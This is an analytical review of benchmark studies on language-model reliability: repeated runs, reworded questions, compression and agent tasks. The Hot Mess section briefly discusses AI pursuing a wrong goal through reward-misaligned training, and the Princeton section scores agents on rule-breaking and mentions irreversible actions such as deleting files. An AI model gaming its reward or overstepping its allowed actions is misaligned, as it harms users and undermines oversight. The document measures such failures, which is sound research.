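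None of the scores measures severity. Humanity's First Exam selects questions for how absurd a wrong answer would look, not for how much harm it would do. In 40% of failed combinations, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small may not matter when counting mugs, but it could when counting medicine tablets.

A wrong answer is less dangerous if it comes with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failed combinations, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. When Carbon did the labelling, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. It isn't clear how useful these warnings are, because nobody counted how often the same models hedged when they were right.

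## Thirty repeats of the same tests: ReasonBench

Six runs per question can show whether a model gives the same answer each time to an easy prompt, but a buyer comparing two benchmark scores also needs to know how much each score would change if the whole test were rerun. Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025) set out to measure this in *ReasonBENCH*. The first version of their study used ten runs per test, and the second, from 2026, used up to thirty.

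The second version makes two comparisons. In one, twelve models answer the same questions from the same plain prompt. In the other, a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, works under ten prompting strategies, which range from asking directly for an answer to searching through many partial solutions. Both comparisons use six tasks:

- 100 puzzles that ask for an expression equal to 24, made from four given numbers
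- 109 college science problems
- 100 programming exercises
- 100 questions that draw on facts from several documents
- 50 Shakespearean sonnets, each with the right rhyme scheme and three required words
- 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam

Every answer counts as right or wrong. With three runs, the typical 95% confidence interval for a model's score was about 5 points wide. It narrowed to 3.2 points with ten runs and 1.9 with thirty.

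### Run Noise and Global Noise

Potamitis and colleagues first put the scores from different benchmarks on a common scale. If x(i, b) is a model's score on run i of benchmark b, then

z(i, b) = (x(i, b) − μ(b)) / σ(b)

where μ(b) and σ(b) are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' runs on that benchmark. The two measures are

Run Noise = the variance of z over repeats of one benchmark, averaged over the six benchmarks

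Global Noise = the variance of z over all of a model's runs on all six benchmarks

Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above average on every run of three benchmarks and one below on every run of the other three. Its Run Noise, the only one of the two metrics that measures run-to-run variance, is zero because its scores are the same on every run. Its Global Noise is about 1 because its scores differ across benchmarks.

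The published Run Noise figures can't be on the scale that these formulas define. Global Noise includes all of Run Noise plus the differences between a model's benchmark averages, so it can't be noticeably smaller, yet in the main results it is smaller for all twelve models. The most likely explanation is that the researchers multiplied Run Noise by 100. On the puzzles, the standard deviation of the models' scores is about 40 points. A model whose score varied by 4 points between runs would therefore have a variance of (4/40)², or 0.01, while the published figures are around 1. An appendix also gives the range of Run Noise across models as 0.029, which is far too small for the figures in the main results. Multiplying every figure by the same number wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

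A more serious problem is that a few highly variable results, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, dominate Run Noise. Potamitis and colleagues report that, because of these results, Run Noise has a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the ordinary standard deviation of the models' scores. The Humanity's Last Exam part of the test has only 50 questions, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answers, so some of the noise may come from the marking.

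### Mini models against nano models

OpenAI's nano models are a tier below its mini models, and the panel includes two nano-mini pairs. The table also shows Gemini 3 Flash, which had the lowest Run Noise of the twelve models.

| Model | Run Noise | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.09 | 1,650 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.73 | 2,917 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.89 | 1,442 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.18 | 1,367 |
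| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 6,475 |

The nano model is noisier in both pairs. Run Noise is a variance, so its square root better shows how far scores move. By that measure, GPT-5 nano varied about 26% more than GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5.4 nano about 15% more than GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate case study that adds GPT-4.1 mini and nano, the mini model again had better scores and a narrower spread. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that greater capacity makes models within a family steadier.

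Lower accuracy alone could produce differences of this size. Under the p(1 − p) formula, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% raises the standard deviation by 15%, and a fall from 85% to 70% raises it by 28%. The nano models do score lower, and the study doesn't adjust for this. Its results show that buyers should expect a nano model's score to vary more, but not that nano models are more erratic than other models with the same accuracy. Humanity's First Exam gave no good evidence of that either.

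The study can't compare full models with their smaller variants, because the panel lacks the flagship of most families. It has GPT-5 mini and nano without GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and nano without GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 without Sonnet or Opus, Gemini 3 Flash without Gemini 3 Pro, and GLM-4.5 Air without GLM-4.5. The panel includes some large open models but no smaller models from the same families, so the only size comparisons within a family are between small models and even smaller ones.

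The small models also differ greatly from one another. Potamitis and colleagues counted how often a run both scored below and cost more than the median for its benchmark. In an analysis of ten models, this happened in 1.7% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash, 13.9% for GPT-5 mini, 45.0% for GPT-5 nano and 60.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku averaged only 387 output tokens, a small fraction of Flash's, so the comparison reflects how much the models reasoned as well as their abilities. GPT-5 nano's output price is a fifth of GPT-5 mini's, but it wrote 77% more, so its output cost more than a third as much.

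The best prompting strategy, Fleet of Agents, raised GPT-4.1 nano's average score from 31% to 55%, but cost about sixty times as much as asking directly. For any budget above about one cent per run, some other model in the panel did better with a plain prompt than GPT-4.1 nano did with any strategy.

### Why two large models were the noisiest

Qwen3 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, which is even larger, had the highest Run Noise. This suggests that size alone does not make models steady.

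One possible cause is that the researchers cut these models off before they had finished. *ReasonBENCH* lists output limits of 200 to 800 tokens, depending on the task, which a reasoning model could easily use up before reaching an answer. Potamitis and colleagues took these limits from earlier work and raised them for newer models where necessary, but they don't give the new limits. R1 averaged about 3,800 output tokens and Qwen3 about 4,300, so the listed limits can't have applied to them in every case. The example command on the study's software page allows 10,000 tokens, and a limit of that size could still have cut off some of the longest answers.

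R1 also scored zero on all ten of its runs of the sonnet task, failing all 500 attempts. This looks more like a formatting or cut-off problem than an inability to write verse. Because the score never changed, the task added nothing to R1's Run Noise, which must have come from the other five tasks.

Some of the variation may also come from how the researchers accessed the models. They list R1 under OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' servers, and Qwen3 under Together, which hosts open models. Different machines or software settings could add variation unrelated to the model itself. Nobody has tested this for these two models, so their variation across repeats is weak evidence about the effect of model size in either direction.

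### What the variance breakdown leaves out

Potamitis and colleagues also divided the variance in individual right-or-wrong results among several sources, including the model, the benchmark, the question and the repeat. In the comparison of models, repeats account for 0.6% of the variance, and 26.7% remains unexplained.

The 0.6% covers only shifts that affect a whole run, such as a model doing slightly worse on everything that time, so it doesn't show that models almost always give the same answers from run to run. If a model gets question 12 right on one run and wrong on the next, while question 30 changes the other way, the total stays the same and those changes fall into the unexplained part.

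The unexplained 26.7% of the variance gives a rough idea of how often answers change between runs. The total variance can't exceed 0.25, so if all of the unexplained part came from such changes, p(1 − p) would average at most about 0.067 across questions, where p is the chance of a correct answer. The chance that two runs disagree on a question is 2p(1 − p), so they would disagree on up to about 13% of questions. The true figure may be lower, because the unexplained part can include other effects that the breakdown doesn't model.

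Neither percentage is much use for detecting rare failures. A question that a model fails once in a thousand runs has a variance of only about 0.001, so adding such failures to every question the model normally solves would barely change the breakdown, even if each failure were disastrous. Thirty runs would usually miss these failures anyway. Even if a model fails a question once in a hundred runs, thirty runs have a 74% chance of containing no failure. The researchers acknowledge that their data can describe averages and moderately bad runs but can't support guarantees about extreme ones.

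### Searching for the cause

The researchers changed four things that might make scores unstable. They ran the temperature and prompt tests only on GPT-4.1 nano, so those results may not hold for larger models or models that reason before answering.

ReasonBench tested three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Two of the nine combinations were uninformative because one always scored 100% and the other always scored zero. Rounding and batching can change a model's output even at temperature zero, and these strategies make many calls in sequence, so a small early change can grow. Fleet of Agents also makes its own random choices about which partial solutions to continue. The test therefore shows that temperature zero doesn't stabilise a complicated procedure, but it is weaker evidence about a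 single direct answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found steadier scores at lower temperatures when they tested direct answers from small reasoning models.

Clearer prompts and more forgiving software for reading the answers raised the average score of all ten strategies, with direct prompting rising from 10.6% to 31.3%. Potamitis and colleagues' figures show wider confidence intervals for eight of the ten strategies, although they say the widths stayed about the same. The average width grew from about 4 points to 5.5. The p(1 − p) formula predicts this widening when a low score rises towards 50%. Better prompts removed systematic failures and, if anything, increased run-to-run variance.

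Changing the **evaluator** was the only step that reduced the variance. In some strategies, the evaluator is a model that judges which partial solutions are worth continuing. On the number puzzles, the researchers replaced this model with an exact check of whether a partial solution could still reach 24. Scores rose and varied less for all three search strategies. These strategies had solved at most about 21% of the puzzles before, so a moderate improvement would normally have increased the variance. The drop suggests that unreliable judgements had caused some of the instability. Few real tasks have an exact check like this, though software tests can sometimes serve a similar purpose.

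### Does more reasoning make a model steadier?

The fourth change was **reasoning effort**. The researchers ran GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each setting. Higher effort used more tokens but did not reliably raise scores, and it did not reduce variance. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, found that more effort made most models much more dependable on Humanity's First Exam.

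Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that both studies tested at several effort levels, and its results don't conflict. On Humanity's First Exam, its family pass^4 was 26.0% at low effort and 31.7% at high effort, but each figure has a margin of about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also didn't benefit from more effort, scoring 46.1% at low and 43.6% at high. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) ran the same model three times at each of three effort levels on 12 tasks in a pilot experiment, and more effort did not steadily improve its scores either. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from testing different models.

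The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement appears. Between low effort and the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on single runs rose by only 2.9 points, but its family pass^4 rose by 18.1 points because that measure requires sixteen correct runs. With ten runs per setting, ReasonBench's typical confidence interval is 3.2 points wide, so a 2.9-point gain could easily look like noise. Potamitis and colleagues also compared effort levels on each question separately, but ten runs are too few for that comparison. If a question went from eight correct runs out of ten to all ten, the improvement would not count as significant, although pass^4 would rise from one third to 1.

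The measure can't explain every case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 12.4 points on single runs, which ReasonBench would probably have detected. Sonnet wrote only 32 reasoning tokens per run at low effort, while Gemini 3 Flash already wrote about 1,000, so Sonnet had more to gain from a higher setting. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a Qwen model counting objects in pictures, with most of the gain coming from the first 6,000 or so reasoning tokens. The model's accuracy was 12.7% with reasoning off, 25.0% with a limit of about 6,000 tokens and 27.2% with no limit.

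However, the range of effort settings is only part of the explanation. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote about 750 reasoning tokens at low effort and still gained almost 31 points of family pass^4 at its highest setting. ReasonBench's task-by-task results also included a minimal setting below low.

The difference in tasks is harder to assess. More effort helped much more with text than with pictures on Humanity's First Exam, and ReasonBench contains only text, so effort should have been more likely to help there. But some ReasonBench questions depend on facts that the model doesn't know, which extra reasoning can't supply.

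Three models gained little reliability from extra effort on these six tasks, but this doesn't establish a general rule that effort fails to improve reliability. A developer would need to test the specific model and task, using enough runs per question to detect a change in pass^4.

Longer reasoning can accompany worse results even at a fixed effort setting. Across GPT-5 nano's thirty runs of the number puzzles, the more expensive runs tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.76). This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is stuck on a puzzle may keep trying for longer.

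### Three repeats of a counting test

DecoyCount, from October 2026, provides repeated results for newer models. Its 1,586 pictures contain features that can cause a wrong count, such as a mirror that seems to double the objects. Six models answered three versions of each question: a plain one, one with a hint about how to count, and a longer word problem that depended on the same count. Zhang and colleagues ran each version three times and excluded 116 word problems with faulty answers from the scoring.

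ReasonBench reports that the spread between runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra on the word problems to 2.47 points for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the plain questions. Its table gives 0.07 and 2.52 for the same results, and lists 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the questions with hints. With 1,470 scored word problems, a spread of 0.07 points means that Astra's best and worst runs differed by one correct answer.

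Three runs are too few to rank the models by consistency. A 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The ranking also changes with the type of question. On plain questions, the standard deviation was 0.61 points for Astra and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the word problems, it was 0.04 for Astra and 0.79 for Flash.

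Combining the three versions gives a slightly better estimate of the standard deviation, which is about 0.4 points for Astra and 1.1 for Kimi K3. It is about 0.6 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is no sign here that the Flash model is less steady. However, the two Gemini models come from different generations, so this isn't a clean comparison between a full model and its smaller variant.

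Zhang and colleagues use the repeats mainly to decide which differences between models are large enough to trust. Pooling all the results, they estimate a standard deviation of 0.70 points and treat two single runs as different only if their scores are at least 1.93 points apart. The rule is sensible for comparing averages, but a model's total score can stay steady while many of its answers change from run to run. If a model always gave the same answer to 90% of the 1,586 questions and had an even chance of getting each of the other 159 right, its total score would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

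## One model family at six sizes: Qwen 3 and related experiments

Families of open models come closer to isolating the effect of size than a company's mini and full models do, because one team trains them to a common design and anyone can run them under the same settings. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in versions with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and so on). Each can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. The versions also differ somewhat in training, because Alibaba distilled the five smaller ones from larger models, according to the Qwen team's 2025 technical report.

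In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran all six versions in both modes. They measured paraphrase sensitivity rather than run-to-run variance. Paraphrase sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when someone rewords a question without changing what it asks. They turned off random sampling, so nearly all the changes they saw should come from the wording.

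### How the paraphrase test worked

The questions came from four older tests: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (obscure facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). GPT-4.1 mini reworded each question several times. The researchers discarded a rewording if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, or if either of two language models judged that the meaning had changed. This left an average of 8.4 rewordings per GSM8K question.

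The mismatch rate is the share of questions where a model's result on the original wording differs from its most common result across the rewordings. A result is either right or wrong on the mathematics tests, but it can also be "not attempted" on the factual tests. A model that answers the original wrongly and doesn't attempt the rewordings therefore has a mismatch, even though it never answered correctly.

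Each cell gives accuracy on the original wording, then the mismatch rate, both in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answers** | | | | |
| 0.6B | 62.7 / 17.7 | 58.9 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 0.0 / 9.1 |
| 1.7B | 83.1 / 11.4 | 80.7 / 11.9 | 16.9 / 23.1 | 1.1 / 21.8 |
| 4B | 90.8 / 5.7 | 90.5 / 7.3 | 35.7 / 19.0 | 1.7 / 20.3 |
| 8B | 93.2 / 4.8 | 81.1 / 8.4 | 47.4 / 15.7 | 3.0 / 16.3 |
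| 14B | 94.6 / 3.3 | 94.4 / 5.6 | 62.6 / 11.7 | 5.0 / 16.3 |
| 32B | 94.2 / 4.1 | 92.5 / 6.2 | 65.2 / 13.7 | 4.2 / 15.0 |
| **Long reasoning** | | | | |
| 0.6B | 84.0 / 12.5 | 90.3 / 11.5 | 21.3 / 20.0 | 0.7 / 28.4 |
| 1.7B | 90.5 / 7.2 | 98.4 / 1.6 | 53.1 / 17.7 | 1.1 / 13.7 |
| 4B | 95.2 / 3.8 | 99.3 / 3.0 | 67.5 / 10.9 | 1.7 / 18.8 |
| 8B | 95.9 / 2.8 | 100.0 / 2.2 | 72.9 / 8.0 | 2.3 / 20.2 |
| 14B | 95.5 / 3.1 | 99.3 / 2.9 | 76.1 / 9.9 | 3.2 / 19.2 |
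| 32B | 95.4 / 3.1 | 100.0 / 2.1 | 81.8 / 9.5 | 3.8 / 20.5 |

Averaged over the four tests, the mismatch rate for direct answers falls from 18% at 0.6B to about 10% at 32B, while accuracy rises from 36% to 64%. With long reasoning, mismatch falls from 18% to 9%, mostly between 0.6B and 1.7B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent and that reasoning also helps. But reasoning left the 0.6B model's average mismatch unchanged, and on SimpleQA it raised mismatch for four of the six sizes. The number of scored questions also differs between the two modes. On TruthfulQA, for example, the 1.7B model has 385 for direct answers and 226 for long reasoning.

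Faulty rewordings probably cause some of the larger models' mismatches. Human annotators agreed with the automatic filter on about 92% of the GSM8K pairs they checked, so up to 8% of the rewordings may have asked something different. When the researchers added GPT-5 as a second judge, the 32B model's mismatch rate for direct answers fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, while the 0.6B model's rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. On MATH-500 with reasoning, the 8B and 32B models solved every question as originally worded, yet each had three mismatches. The other sizes from 1.7B up had two to four. A few bad rewordings shared by all the models would produce counts like these.

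### Does size matter beyond accuracy?

Lower accuracy alone would make the small models less steady, but the study also helps to separate steadiness from accuracy by measuring the chance that a model gets one of two randomly chosen wordings of the same question right and the other wrong. On GSM8K, when the models answer directly, this chance is 23% for the 0.6B model and 9% for the 32B model. If every question were equally hard for a model, the chance would be 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy over all the wordings, which gives 49% for the 0.6B model and 20% for the 32B model.

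Both models, and the four sizes between them, therefore show a little under half of the disagreement possible at their accuracy. On school mathematics, the small models are about as steady as their accuracy predicts. On MATH-500, however, the three smallest models show 26% to 31% of the possible disagreement and the three largest show 14% to 23%, so the small models look less steady than their accuracy predicts. Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 150 questions.

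The share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording would be another useful check, but the published tables give inconsistent values for it. For the 0.6B model on GSM8K, one table lists 22.2% and another lists 46.1%.

### When larger models guess more

On SimpleQA, the 0.6B model answering directly had the lowest mismatch of any size, because it declined 90% of the questions and got the rest wrong. Larger models declined less often but still rarely answered correctly. The 14B model declined only 25% of the questions, got 70% wrong and got 5% right. A buyer who cares about severe failures might well prefer the smallest model's refusals here.

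Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues described this pattern in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models and found that the larger and more heavily trained ones avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Those models still failed on some easy questions, as the strongest models of 2026 do on Humanity's First Exam.

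Later results don't support the paper's title as a general rule. With long reasoning, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA is 78% for Qwen 3 at 1.7B, 37% at 14B and 50% at 32B, so the two larger models guess less than the smallest. Newer models can also be less sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score over ten similar prompts. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter score, while Qwen 3 32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

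### Steady because it is always wrong

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five rewordings. The model's answer was always the option it gave the highest probability. Like the Qwen 3 study, the paper measures paraphrase sensitivity. A model is consistent on a question if it picks the same option for all six wordings, whether or not that option is right.

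Accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may give the same answer however a question is worded because they understand it poorly.

The accuracy table suggests a simpler explanation for much of the negative correlation. Six of the small models, from five developers, all average 24%, and their scores on each benchmark are within a point of one another. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. The most likely reason for such similar scores is that these models picked the same option every time, such as option 1, and were right only when the correct answer was there. The chance of success, p, is then 1 on those questions and 0 on all the others. Since p(1 − p) is zero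 in both cases, the models appear perfectly consistent even though they answer about three in four questions incorrectly.

These six are about a quarter of the small models, and the correlation could be much weaker without them. Lunardi and colleagues don't report that figure. One of the six, Google's Gemma 7B, has a revised version that scored 59%, so the original may have had trouble with the answer format. The correlation of −0.51 is therefore poor evidence that small models become less consistent as they improve.

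### Ten repeats of the same question

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers varied between runs. They asked each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent | Consistently wrong | Consistent at temperature 1.0 |
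|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0% | 53% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5% | 79% | 22% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5% | 74% | 33% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.0% | 99% | 29% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 98% | 18% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.6% | 96% | 15% | 87% |

The first three columns of figures are for temperature 0.3, at which every model was most consistent. The small models answered consistently on 53% to 79% of questions and the medium-sized ones on 96% to 99%. The published table lists Llama 3 8B's consistently wrong share as 104%, which is evidently a typo for about 10%.

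Accuracy explains only part of this gap. Mixtral was 5.5 points more accurate than Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the share of questions on which it was consistent was 20 points higher. This suggests, more strongly than the Qwen 3 results do, that a larger model can be more consistent than a small one of similar accuracy.

The results still don't show that size is the cause. The two versions of Llama 3 8B are the same size, but the one trained to follow instructions was consistent on 79% of questions and the other on 53%. Mixtral is also an awkward example of a larger model, because it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Pinhanez and colleagues add that the bigger models may have seen more of the questions in training. The models also had to answer within three tokens, so the results are little evidence of how reasoning models behave.

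Most of Mixtral's failures were systematic, since it was consistently wrong on 29% of the questions. Lowering the temperature made some of the small models' varying answers consistently wrong. DeepSeek 7B was consistently wrong on 10% of questions at temperature 1.0 and 33% at 0.3, while its accuracy rose by only two points.

At temperature 0.3, the instruction-tuned 2B and 8B models in IBM's Granite 3.1 family were each consistent on 75% of questions in MedQA, a medical exam with five options per question. Without instruction tuning, the 2B model was consistent on 49% of questions and the 8B model on 40%. Nearly all of the 2B model's extra consistency came from repeating wrong answers. It was consistently wrong on 39% of questions and consistently right on 9%.

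The nine-in-ten rule is too loose to detect rare failures, because a model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would still pass it on 74% of questions. Inconsistency is even harder to see in total scores, as in the counting test. Llama 3 8B's total score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, although the model gave inconsistent answers to almost half the questions.

### Bias and variance on easy and hard questions

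Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of error remains as models grow. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

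They tested Qwen 3 with long reasoning, at sizes up to 32B, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. Their variance therefore combines run-to-run variance with sensitivity to the prompt, though the wording of each question stayed the same. They sorted the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty.

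Larger models had lower error at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance also fell with size. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but the Llama 3 models didn't.

Variance can fall as models get larger even while its share of the error rises. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.10 and 0.12, the large model's variance is 40% lower but makes up 55% of its error instead of 40%. On the hard questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as model size increased. This is compatible with the Qwen 3 paraphrase results, because the mismatch rate is how often results change, not divided by the total error.

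The distinction between bias and variance affects how a developer can reduce the remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Averaging reduced variance in proportion to group size and left bias unchanged. If a larger model's errors on hard questions are mostly variance, averaging several answers will help it more than it helps a small model that keeps making the same mistake. Averaging works for answers to questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

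Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. On questions that needed similar amounts of reasoning, all the Qwen 3 sizes were nearly equally incoherent. When a model answered the same question many times, the longer half of its runs was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about as accurate. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all the commercial models tested except Claude Sonnet 4. As in ReasonBench, an unusually long run can be a sign of a problem even where a higher effort setting does no harm.

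Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably, so most of their remaining error was variance. The researchers predict that failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction extrapolates a long way from multiple-choice questions and a toy problem. The tasks also had clear right answers, so the experiments couldn't test the effect of training that rewards the wrong thing, which the researchers expect would produce bias.

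Thirty runs per question were enough for stable averages over a whole test, but for any single question, more runs kept producing rare answers that had not appeared in the first thirty.

### How compression changes which questions a model fails

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why storing a model's parameters at lower precision can change many answers while barely changing the average score. A model's chosen answer usually leads the other options by a wider margin when it is right than when it is wrong. Lower precision therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and the changed wrong answers become right slightly more often than chance would predict.

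Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and rounding spoils 3% of the right answers and corrects 12% of the wrong ones. The model now fails 24 questions it used to solve and solves 24 it used to fail, so its score is still 80%. A customer whose work depends on the 24 lost questions would see a new systematic failure that doesn't show up in the benchmark score. These changes, called flips, differ from paraphrase sensitivity and run-to-run variance because the model has changed while the wording stays the same.

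Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied the first step of this process in 802 altered copies of 19 open models, most with lower precision or missing parts. She fed each copy and its original the same text and checked, at every position, whether both ranked the same next token first. The share of positions where the top token changed was almost equal to the total variation between the two models' predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities), with a median ratio of 1.05.

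A small shift in scores changes the chosen token only where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, but such near-ties are common. At the median, the original models had an exact tie for first place at 1.2% of positions, because their 16-bit scores are coarse. If compression changed 3% of choices independently, a 100-token answer would have a 95% chance of containing at least one change. Most changed tokens do no harm, and Almeida Felicio didn't measure how many lead to a wrong final answer. At two bits per parameter, 94% to 100% of the choices changed.

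Even without compression, some answers change when the same model runs on different software, restarts or processes a different batch. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make decisions in a single step, describes work in which Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the changes beyond this baseline. A tester who skips the baseline will mistake ordinary run-to-run variation for an effect of compression.

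Distillation can raise a model's score while adding errors to its reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), training Qwen 3 8B on a stronger model's worked answers raised its MedQA score from 74.7% to 84.1%. After training, a judge model flagged errors in 50.3% of its reasoning steps, up from 30.6%. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the same model judged the reasoning before and after training. Larger Qwen 3 models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The extra errors don't prove that the final answers are less reliable, but they make the written reasoning less useful for checking those answers.

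*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares two distilled models with their teacher, Kimi K3, on the same 5,000 chemical reactions. The teacher solved 57% of them and the 8B student solved 43%, but the student solved 765 reactions that the teacher missed, and the two models' successes overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The 27B student solved 80% but failed 288 reactions that the teacher solved, a tenth of the teacher's successes. Each model has only one recorded result per reaction, so run-to-run variance could account for some of those 288 failures.

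## Agents on repeated tasks: the Princeton reliability study

An agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a booking system, can do damage by itself, whereas a wrong prediction of a chemical reaction does damage only if a chemist acts on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running every task repeatedly. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers conclude that accuracy rose a great deal over those two years and reliability only a little. They also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

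### How the researchers ran the agents

The study uses two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, reading files and combining what the agent finds into one short answer. Tau-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where a second model plays the customer and the agent looks up and changes bookings. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in exactly the right state.

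Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because they were faulty. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for tau-bench, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks asked for flights on dates already past. GPT-5.2 at its xhigh effort setting scored 67.7% on the remaining 26 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page. Princeton reports 51.6% for all 50, which implies a score of about 34% on the faulty ones.

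The protocol specifies five runs per task, at temperature zero for models that allow it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they changed the format of dates and field names, or made tools fail.

Most agents handled the tool failures well, but the test was mild. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault and then usually repeated the call successfully. According to the published code, it failed to recover in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of those cases, so only about 2% of all calls ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

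### Four dimensions and one formula

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy survives rewording, tool faults and changes of format.
- **Predictability** is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
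- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The measure that bears most directly on rare failures is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent solved it every time, 0.36 if it solved it four times and 0.04 if it solved it three times. A task that the agent never solved also scores 1.

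Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4p(1 − p). Outcome consistency is therefore the run-to-run variance, p(1 − p), rescaled so that 1 means no variance and 0 means the maximum. Using fewer runs raises the score on average. A task with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The first public version of the study got this calculation wrong. According to the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a mismatch between two ways of estimating variance gave a zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four outside readers spotted the error. The old scores are still useful because each one is the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. For GPT-5.2 at xhigh, that was 22 of all 50 tasks and 14 of the 26 sound ones, which leaves only 8 of the 24 faulty ones. Most of the faulty airline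 tasks therefore added run-to-run variance, whereas the faulty physics questions in the earlier audit looked like systematic failures.

### Do larger models vary more?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are sometimes less consistent because they have more ways of solving a task, so their runs differ more. A simpler explanation is that smaller models may fail the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency, as it did for the weakest models in the multiple-choice tests. The researchers note that some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they fail them every time, but they don't apply this reasoning to model size.

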